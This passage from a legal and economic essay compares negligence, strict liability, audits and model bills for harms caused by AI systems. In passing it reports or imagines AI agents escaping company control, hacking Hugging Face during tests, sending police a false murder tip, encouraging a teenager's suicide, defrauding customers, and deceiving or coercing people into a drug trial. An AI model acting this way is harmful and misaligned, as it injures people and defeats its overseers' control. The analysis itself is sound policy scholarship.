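*Ultramares* was about lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a woman in California slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. An appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, because it had encouraged shoppers to rely on its seal. A parent who bought a talking toy because of an auditor's seal would have a similar argument, but the neighbour whose house burned down would not, because the neighbour never saw the seal. An Illinois auditor could also point out that it had checked the developer's framework and had never called any toy safe.

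A European case involved the same gap between checking a company's procedures and checking its product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certification was meant to protect patients, but that certifiers had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something was wrong. The court left national courts to decide whether the certifier had to pay compensation.

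An AI auditor with a similar duty could not ignore a warning in the logs it was reading, but it would not have to find every hidden ability. That seems a fair standard for harms nobody can foresee, because it holds auditors responsible for careless work without expecting them to predict those harms. A legislature that requires audits could write this duty into the law, which would be clearer than leaving courts to work it out from cases in other industries.

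### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software that scores or ranks job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group and divides that by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so the audit could miss a tool that rejected every applicant over 50.

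For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. This does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have concluded that theirs was exempt because a human made the final decision. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell a company that has nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

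The city's own checks were not much better. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city consumer protection department's enforcement of the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had relied mostly on complaints and received only two in two years, probably because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

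Illinois avoids part of this problem because its law covers developers based on computing power and revenue, which leave less room for argument than whether software influenced a hiring decision. From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A missing audit should be easy to notice. A shallow one could still go unnoticed, as the hiring audits did, if officials only check that it exists.

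### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms choose and pay their auditors. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform has met its duties, including the duty to assess the risks it poses to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

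The law is stricter than Illinois's about what follows an audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission receives the full version, so it can check the evidence behind a redacted conclusion. Illinois officials may have to work from the same redacted report as the public.

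But the audits are slow. The first platforms had to assess their risks by late summer 2023, and the public first saw the auditors' reports in November 2024. In between, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first giving the Commission an assessment of whether this might be addictive, especially for children. The Commission opened an investigation within weeks, in April 2024, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August, three months before the public could read the first audits, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently.

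## Whether liability makes companies look for unknown harms

Most of these laws largely let a developer decide how hard to search its models for harm. The prospect of paying damages could make the developer search harder, depending mainly on whether it must pay for harms it didn't know about.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the least-cost avoider pay, which is the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. FoloToy was probably the least-cost avoider for the Kumma bear, because it could have found the fault in about an hour, while OpenAI would have had to imagine every product its customers might build. OpenAI would more likely be the least-cost avoider for a dangerous ability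 hidden in GPT-4o itself.

This comparison is difficult for a harm that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what preventing it would involve. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more useful test, which holds liable the party in the best position to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. A court using this test has to decide who should have been working out the right precaution, but not what that precaution was.

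In negligence cases, judges weigh precautions against risks themselves. *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in that case, known as the Hand formula, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*). The court made the barge's owner bear part of the loss because someone should have been on board during working hours.

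When economists decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, they count only the harm it would prevent. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. With no care, its probability is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by 5. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces the expected harm by only 2, so moderate care is best even though high care would prevent more accidents.

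### A $2 million audit

An audit is also a precaution, although by itself it only provides information. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. If the flaw is there, the audit finds it 60% of the time, and the developer then fixes it at no extra cost.

Without the audit, the expected harm (the average over many such models) is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. The audit prevents 60% of that, or $3 million, and leaves $2 million. It is worth doing, since it prevents more harm than it costs. But the developer will compare its own costs, which depend on the liability rule:

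| Rule | Developer's expected cost with the audit | Without the audit | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4 million ($2 million for the audit, $2 million in damages) | $5 million | Audit |
| Negligence, for known flaws only | $2 million | Nothing | No audit |
| Negligence, with a duty to test | $2 million | $5 million | Audit |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm its model causes, so it saves money whenever an audit costs less than the harm the audit prevents.

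Under the second rule, the developer is liable only if it knew about a flaw and failed to fix it. A developer that audits will fix the flaws it finds and owe nothing for those it misses. But it would also have owed nothing without the $2 million audit, because it would have known of no flaws. The developer therefore saves $2 million by not auditing, and victims bear the full $5 million of harm.

Under the third rule, a developer that skips a worthwhile audit counts as careless and pays for the harm. A developer that audits has taken reasonable care, so it doesn't pay for what the audit missed. The developer therefore audits, but victims still bear the remaining $2 million.

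Economists have reached similar conclusions in more general models. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount about their risks, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. They also report an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that negligence can make companies spend too much on information, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability altogether. In the example, an audit that satisfies the court frees the developer from $5 million of liability but prevents only $3 million of harm, so the developer would pay $4 million for the audit if it believed that a court would require it.

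The example assumes that everyone knows the flaw's probability is 10%. For harms that nobody has foreseen, there may be no records to estimate it from. Under strict liability, the developer acts on its own guess, and the audit is worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw is above about 7%. An optimistic developer that guesses 5% will skip it. Under a duty to test, a court estimates the probability, but only after the accident, when the danger may look more obvious than it was.

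A victim who relies on a duty to test must also prove that the missing test made a difference. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will be hard because AI models are so opaque. In the example, a victim could probably manage it, since the audit would have found the flaw more often than not. Suppose instead that the only available audit costs $1 million and finds 40% of such flaws. It would still be worth doing, because it prevents $2 million of harm, but a developer that skipped it could argue that the audit would probably have missed the flaw anyway, and might pay nothing.

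Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For instance, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the user would have heeded a warning. They could also presume that a skipped test would have found the flaw. Without such a presumption, a duty to test would be weakest for flaws that are hard to find.

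Insurance can also make ignorance attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a company with access to insurance may prefer not to learn how risky it is, even when the information is free. A company that investigates may discover that it is a bad risk and has to spend more on insurance and precautions. If it stays ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk.

### When test results become evidence

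The table also assumes that an audit doesn't increase the damages for flaws it fails to remove. Ramakrishnan's main objection to relying on liability is that an audit may increase them. A company that investigates its product's dangers creates documents that may help a victim's lawyer prove that the product caused the injury, or that the company knew of the risk. If the lawyer proves that the company knew, a jury may punish it by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

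Lawyers know this problem from toxic-substance cases. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be worse for AI, because regulators have long been able to demand tests or investigations of products such as chemicals and cars, while AI developers have faced less of that pressure. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to investigate the technology's dangers, because they employ so many of the leading experts.

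Damages don't have to rise very much to change the developer's decision. In the example, the audit leaves $2 million of expected damages under strict liability. If the audit's records raised those damages by more than half, the developer's total cost would exceed $5 million and it would do better without the audit. AI audits can easily produce damaging records because, as Liu and Yang found, many of the problems they report are false or trivial. A developer can't act on every report, and after an accident a lawyer can use the one that predicted it as evidence.

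Switching from negligence to strict liability would solve only part of this problem, because evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability makes evidence about causes more dangerous to the company, since proof that its model caused the harm may be all a victim needs to win.

He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Either rule therefore gives the developer a reason to publish, even though publishing is riskier. Under negligence, though, a court might treat publishing as careless, which gives the developer a reason not to do it.

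*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), argues by contrast that documenting safety work reduces the liability of responsible developers. It cites, among other evidence, a study of the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure.

A case against OpenAI gives this view some support. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. OpenAI's testing was thus part of both the family's claim and the company's defence.

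These views are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of records. A company's records help it in court if they show that it searched thoroughly and fixed what it found, but hurt it if they describe a danger that it left alone. Liability therefore probably encourages developers to look for flaws they expect they can fix, but may discourage them from studying dangers with no known remedy. Some of the gravest risks, such as a model that evades human control, could be among those dangers.

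Kierans and colleagues report a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The way the industry was governed encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted even though companies followed the formal procedures.

### Duties, privileges and compulsory audits

One answer is to impose a duty to investigate, so that companies can be held liable for failing to look. American courts have done this before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm they might have avoided if they'd had working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had no radio either, but the court, again with Judge Hand writing, held the owner liable. A radio cost little compared with the cargo. Since its only use against a storm was to warn the crew, the ruling amounts to a duty to find out about danger. Under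 this reasoning, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals had skipped the same test.

In *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applied a similar duty to companies that made insulation containing asbestos. The court expected the companies to have an expert's knowledge of their products and to test them. None had tested how the insulation affected the workers who installed it.

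*AI Insight Forum*, Arnold's (2023) statement to the US Senate, proposed a duty to test AI models for unexpected abilities, with an agency that updates the requirements as methods improve. Arnold warned that without legislation, courts might treat harm from those abilities as unforeseeable. An agency can tell developers beforehand which tests they must run. A general duty to search reasonably would cover more than a fixed list of tests, but it would leave developers unsure how much searching is enough.

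Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a case if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ competent independent auditors. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to employ such auditors.

These penalties could offset the legal risk of keeping audit records. Suppose an audit's records would double the damages for flaws it missed. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $6 million with the audit and $5 million without it. Raising the damages for unaudited developers by more than a fifth would make the audit cheaper again. But the penalties apply only when a victim wins, so a developer that stayed ignorant would never pay them under a rule that excuses all unknown flaws.

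A second answer is legal privilege, which would keep audit findings out of court. American companies already try to get it by having their lawyers commission investigations, but they can't rely on it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. Legislation could protect findings more clearly. Federal law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the causes of accidents out of lawsuits for damages.

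*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) offers a theoretical argument for allowing some secrecy. In its model, companies investigate their products more if they may keep unfavourable results quiet, and the gain from this can outweigh what consumers lose by not seeing the results. This holds when companies face no liability and when they are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, companies are indifferent about revealing the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary.

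Polinsky and Shavell's model concerns telling consumers about risks, not giving documents to a court, so it supports privilege only indirectly. Privilege would also deny victims the evidence that NTIA hopes audits will give them, and a developer could use it to hide a danger it had decided to ignore. A conditional privilege seems better. Several American states protect companies' environmental audits, usually only if the company promptly corrects the violations it finds. An AI law could similarly protect findings about dangers that a developer reports to a regulator and fixes, though this would do little for dangers the developer doesn't know how to fix.

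Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove developers' reasons to stay ignorant, so he also wants compulsory outside audits. Developers could then no longer save money by refusing one.

A developer required to get an audit could still save money by choosing a poor one, so the liability rule would still matter. Suppose a $200,000 review satisfies the law but finds only 5% of serious flaws. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $4.95 million with the review and $4 million with the thorough audit, so it would choose the audit. If it were liable only for known flaws, it would pay $200,000 with the review and $2 million with the audit, so it would choose the review. Illinois developers will face something like this choice, since they may pick their own auditors and the state's law doesn't mention testing the model.

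### Evidence from medical devices and cars

Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to liability comes from the medical device industry, although researchers there have mostly measured patents and new products, not safety testing.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied implant materials. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after unexpected problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits over breast implants at about the same time. Suppliers grew worried about every kind of implant, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

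The researchers compared how patenting of implants and of other medical devices changed after 1990, using American patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American implant makers cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign materials. This suggests that the loss of suppliers was an important cause, not just falling demand for implants.

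DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their own patenting of polymers, probably because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted materials suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, though the researchers did not try to measure the law's effect precisely. They estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer implant failures.

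Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI, where large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones that might go bankrupt. A developer facing liability for talking toys might find it cheaper to refuse all toymakers than to test how its model behaves with children. Refusing them would have prevented Kumma's faults, but refusing hospitals for the same reason could deprive patients of useful products. The comparison has limits, because a polymer supplier could do little to make an implant safe, while a developer can retrain its model or restrict what it does in a particular product.

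Lawsuits against the device makers had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products of the type at issue. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The decline did not spread to other types of product, and the companies did not reduce their patenting. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, so the companies seem to have put effort into safety as well as holding back products.

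Older studies are more favourable to liability. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also tended to spend more on research and development, according to Galasso and Luo. This is only a correlation. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to want safer equipment.

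Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that companies haven't disclosed. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that investigations by lawyers for injured drivers and passengers have helped start car recalls. In a negligence case, lawyers have a particular reason to examine a company's tests and internal discussions, because they must prove that the company was careless. These investigations begin after their clients have been hurt, but may protect other people.

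The device study also supports Ramakrishnan's concern about evidence. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of injuries and malfunctions, covering 100 types of device, in a non-public database. Galasso and Luo found that the likelihood of lawsuits depended substantially on whether such reports were public. Confidential reporting let the regulator learn about problems without informing lawyers, but it also kept the reports from patients and doctors choosing a device.

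## Negligence or strict liability for developers

American courts will settle the liability rule for AI developers case by case unless legislators set one first. Most scholars who have written about AI liability want something stricter than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, with changes that would make claims easier to win. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027). He would also add punitive damages that reflect how much worse an accident could have been.

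The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Both would make it easier to recover damages from a developer whose model fails badly, and neither would make developers pay for every crime committed with a chatbot's help.

### Misuse by other people

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner enough programming to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. The lessons helped cause the theft, so a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay. He thinks almost no court would accept that result.

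His broader objection is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm a feature causes but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose a feature is worth $10 million in total, of which the developer earns $2 million, and it causes $3 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $7 million better off with the feature. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million on the feature, so it would leave it out. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing, because offering the feature was reasonable.

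The developer of a general-purpose model makes many choices, such as how freely the model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay damages whenever someone uses an answer to take an overdose, it will probably train the model to refuse questions that most people ask for good reasons.

Weil answers that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI development and hold developers liable for the harm. Shavell has made the same argument about risky activities in general. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 million would make the feature worth offering. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer could take a general subsidy and still block the feature, since blocking it would save $3 million in damages. The government would have to subsidise specific abilities in specific circumstances, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

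A narrower kind of strict liability would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan associates this version with Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson. It would not cover the programming tutor. But he thinks the line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably be covered, but a model that finds weaknesses in complicated code might not be. They differ in how much risk each adds and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which courts already consider in negligence cases. This is a better argument against judges drawing the line than against legislatures, which can pick a number, as California did with its threshold for computing power.

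A developer would probably owe nothing in negligence for misuse that nobody foresaw. It would probably owe nothing under the narrower version of strict liability too. It would have to pay only if a court or legislature counted the model's ability as abnormally dangerous, which is unlikely for an ability that seemed harmless until someone misused it.

### Proving carelessness

Weil's case rests largely on how poorly anyone understands these models. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to identify something a careful developer would have done differently. If nobody knows a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving people, there may be nothing to identify, because the developer could have taken every known precaution and still released something dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, similarly argued in recommendations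 on the US Senate's plans for AI that reasonable care cannot eliminate a risk nobody can anticipate. It therefore wanted strict liability for the most advanced models. For somewhat less capable ones, it proposed that courts presume negligence unless the developer proves otherwise.

Most of the evidence about whether a developer was careless is inside the company. Kierans and colleagues observe that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability difficult to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls having to prove negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" for victims.

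Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic. He expects that when a model behaves outrageously, the victim will usually be able to find evidence of carelessness, and he cites the allegations of rushed testing in the Raine case and similar lawsuits. But finding evidence costs money, and the uncertainty lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may stop some people from suing.

His remedy is a malfunction rule. It resembles a rule in product liability and an older one in negligence called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a Liverpool shop and hit a passer-by, who couldn't show what the shop's staff had done wrong. The court ruled for him anyway, because barrels don't normally fall on people unless somebody has been careless.

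Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a victim could similarly get to a jury just by showing that the model malfunctioned. He suggests several possible definitions of a malfunction:

- A human who did the same thing would have committed a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud.
- The behaviour violated clear expectations that society has about safety.
- The behaviour went against the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

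The jury could then find the developer careless without any other evidence. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

The attack on Hugging Face would easily count as a malfunction, since hacking is a crime when a person does it. Kumma is harder to classify, because accurately explaining how to light a match isn't a crime, and adults expect a chatbot to do it. Parents expect a toy not to, which counts more against FoloToy than against OpenAI.

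The malfunction rule would help a victim prove carelessness, but the developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind. Under the weaker version, a jury could also hear about the developer's tests and decide that the developer had been careful enough. Strict liability would make that second defence irrelevant.

Negligence law has another gap that easier proof would not fill, which Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black hole. American courts rarely make careless people pay for purely financial losses or emotional distress. If a developer carelessly trains an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because the developer had no legal duty to protect them from that kind of loss. The customer can't sue the agent for fraud either, because it isn't a legal person. A child severely distressed by a chatbot's talk about sex could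 have the same problem.

Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a wider duty, requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would help victims of a hacking agent, because many of their losses are purely financial.

### The amount of risky activity

Shavell and other economists argue that the threat of a negligence claim gives people a reason to drive carefully but not to drive less, because courts rarely ask whether a journey was worth making. This is an argument for strict liability even when carelessness is easy to prove.

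Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution when it tests how well its agents can hack, and each test still causes an average of $50,000 of harm to outsiders. If a test is worth only $20,000 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer shouldn't run it. A developer liable only for negligence will run it anyway, perhaps thousands of times. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of $30,000 on each test and stop.

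A court could deal with part of this problem under negligence. Ramakrishnan would have it consider whether a developer was justified in releasing a dangerous model at all, as well as whether it did so carefully. A court could also consider whether a developer should have run a particular test. But few juries could judge whether the five-thousandth test was worth running, so the economists' argument still has some force.

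That argument is weaker when the activity also helps the public. Testing a model's hacking ability is one way to discover dangers. If each test gave the rest of society a warning worth $100,000, it would be well worth running, but the strictly liable developer would still lose $30,000 on it and stop testing.

### Proving what caused the harm

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to show that carelessness, such as a skipped test, caused the injury. The presumption Ramakrishnan suggests for skipped tests would also remove much of that burden.

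A victim would have to prove that the model caused the injury under either negligence or strict liability. Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals a year, and the number rises to 130 after a developer releases a model that is good at hacking. If nothing else changed, the release caused about 30 of the attacks, but nobody can tell which ones. Each hospital can show only a 23% chance that the release caused the attack on it. Courts usually require more than 50%, so all 130 hospitals would lose, even under strict liability.

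Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills.

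Dividing liability this way would be harder for AI. The companies sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal. There are also no sales figures for criminal use. A court could instead make the developer in the example pay each hospital 23% of its losses, but that would require reliable figures for how many attacks would have happened without its model.

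### Open weights

Supporters of strict liability can argue that a developer can't recall or monitor published weights, so the threat of damages can't affect how people use the model after the developer decides to publish it. If the developer is liable for only some of the possible harm, it will publish too readily.

Ramakrishnan would rather let a court weigh the decision to publish a model's weights in a negligence case, where it could count the benefits of publication. Public weights allow independent researchers to study a model's safety, and they reduce the power of a few large companies. They may also help people defend computer networks more than they help attackers, although he regards that as an open question. He expects the balance to shift towards publication, because withholding one more model will prevent less harm once many models can carry out cyberattacks.

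Strict liability could curtail open development, which Kahn lists among its disadvantages. The worry is especially reasonable for harms nobody foresaw. A stranger might download a model, train it for years and give it an ability the original developer never imagined. If the developer had to pay for any harm that followed, it could never know how much a release might cost. But a developer that can't correct its mistakes after release has more reason to search for them beforehand, so a court could hold it to a higher standard of testing without making it strictly liable.

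### Is building a model abnormally dangerous?

Courts don't need new legislation to apply strict liability if they decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous. The usual example is blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six things for a court to consider:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
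- how common the activity is
- whether it is in an unsuitable place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The *Restatement (Third)* replaces this list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that developers should be strictly liable because building systems with unpredictable abilities is inherently dangerous. The incidents of 2026 give this argument only limited support. Agents escaped the control of well-funded companies, but most of the known harm was small, and the companies' own accounts suggest that ordinary care could have removed much of the risk.

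The common-usage requirement is another obstacle. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, but an activity can count as common even when few companies carry it out. The *Restatement (Third)* gives the example of a company that supplies electricity or gas to most of the buildings in a community. Its activity is common because the wires and pipes are everywhere. AI models are becoming similarly widespread. Ramakrishnan expects that dangerous abilities will spread too, and that developers will then find it easier to argue that their work isn't abnormal.

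Developers who release a model can also point out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers strictly liable for what buyers do with dangerous goods such as guns. That argument is much weaker when a developer runs the model itself. In the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was using its own agents, so it was more like a company that sets off explosives than one that sells them. Under existing law, strict liability may fit internal testing better than public release.

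Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity does not cover every kind of harm. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting in Washington State frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because the risks that make blasting abnormally dangerous are flying debris and violent shaking, not frightened animals. English law has a similar limit. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into a water company's borehole. The tannery did not have to pay because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage at the time of the spills.

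By the same reasoning, the risk that its models might help someone build a biological weapon could subject a developer to strict liability that does not cover the false murder tip Anthropic's agent sent to the police. Strict liability therefore removes the question of whether the developer was careful, but judges in these cases still considered, in some form, which harms could have been foreseen. A legislature that wants developers to pay for unforeseen harms would have to state that explicitly in the law.

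### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs that much or a hundred times more. Weil would make developers pay for this risk before such a disaster happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it.

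Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. A court can award them compensation. But a system that would do that might have done something far worse in a different setting, and Weil thinks the developer should also pay for having taken that risk.

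Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The developer could pay almost none of the $1 trillion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of first causing a small accident, with $2 million of harm. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are $100 million, so it has as much reason to fix the flaw as if it could pay for the disaster.

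American law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages usually require proof of malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil would drop this requirement, because a careful developer can still create an enormous risk. The US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 500 times the compensation. Under *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), juries may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, which seems to include everyone who might have died in a disaster.

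Supporters of Weil's proposal can cite *TXO Production v Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the company's scheme could have caused far larger losses. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil's proposal would cover developers who had not.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 or more. If nobody had imagined the disaster, the court would have to infer from the smaller accident both that the disaster was possible and how likely it was. Some flaws might also cause no smaller accident first, so there would be no earlier case in which to make the developer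 pay.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Some scholars would use vicarious liability, under which one party pays for another's wrong. If a delivery driver on the job carelessly runs over a pedestrian, the delivery company has to pay, however well it chose and supervised the driver. A developer would be liable for an AI agent's wrongs in the same way. Ramakrishnan points out that this is really strict liability, since the developer would pay even if its own staff had done nothing wrong.

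An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. An AI agent has no legal duties to break. Courts could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would be liable. That might work reasonably well for hacking or fraud, although a court would have to decide what it means for software to intend something.

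Negligence is hard to judge in an AI agent because there is no standard of care for one. Courts compare a driver with a reasonable driver. Suppose an agent checks some software and finds a thousand flaws that human experts would have missed, but misses one that any student would have spotted. A reasonable human would have done better on that flaw and much worse overall. The court could compare the agent with other agents, but it would have to choose which ones. If it chose the best available, an agent that counted as careful in January might count as careless by June because a competitor had released a better one. Ramakrishnan calls this the baseline problem.

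LawAI proposes giving AI agents real legal duties, so that courts can judge them as they are instead of treating them as imaginary people. Legislators would still need to decide how much care to require.

Vicarious liability would also change whose foresight matters. The delivery company is liable for its driver's carelessness even if its managers never imagined the accident, but whether the driver was careless depends partly on what a reasonable driver would have foreseen. Similarly, a court would have to consider what an AI agent should have foreseen. An agent may have information about its task that nobody at the developer has, so the rule could cover some harms that surprised the developer. It would not obviously cover a harm that neither the developer nor the agent could have foreseen.

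### What the bills do with a harm nobody foresaw

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Several newer proposals would go further.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare developing, training and releasing the most advanced models to be abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide this themselves. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

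Unlike the Illinois, California and New York laws, the model bill adds up separate accidents over twelve months. The 200 burned children in the earlier example would still fall short of the threshold, but 500 would meet it even if every fire was in a different town. Below the threshold, victims would have only the claims they have now.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Foreseeability might still matter, because the bill excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a "proximate cause", and American courts often decide proximate cause by considering what was foreseeable.

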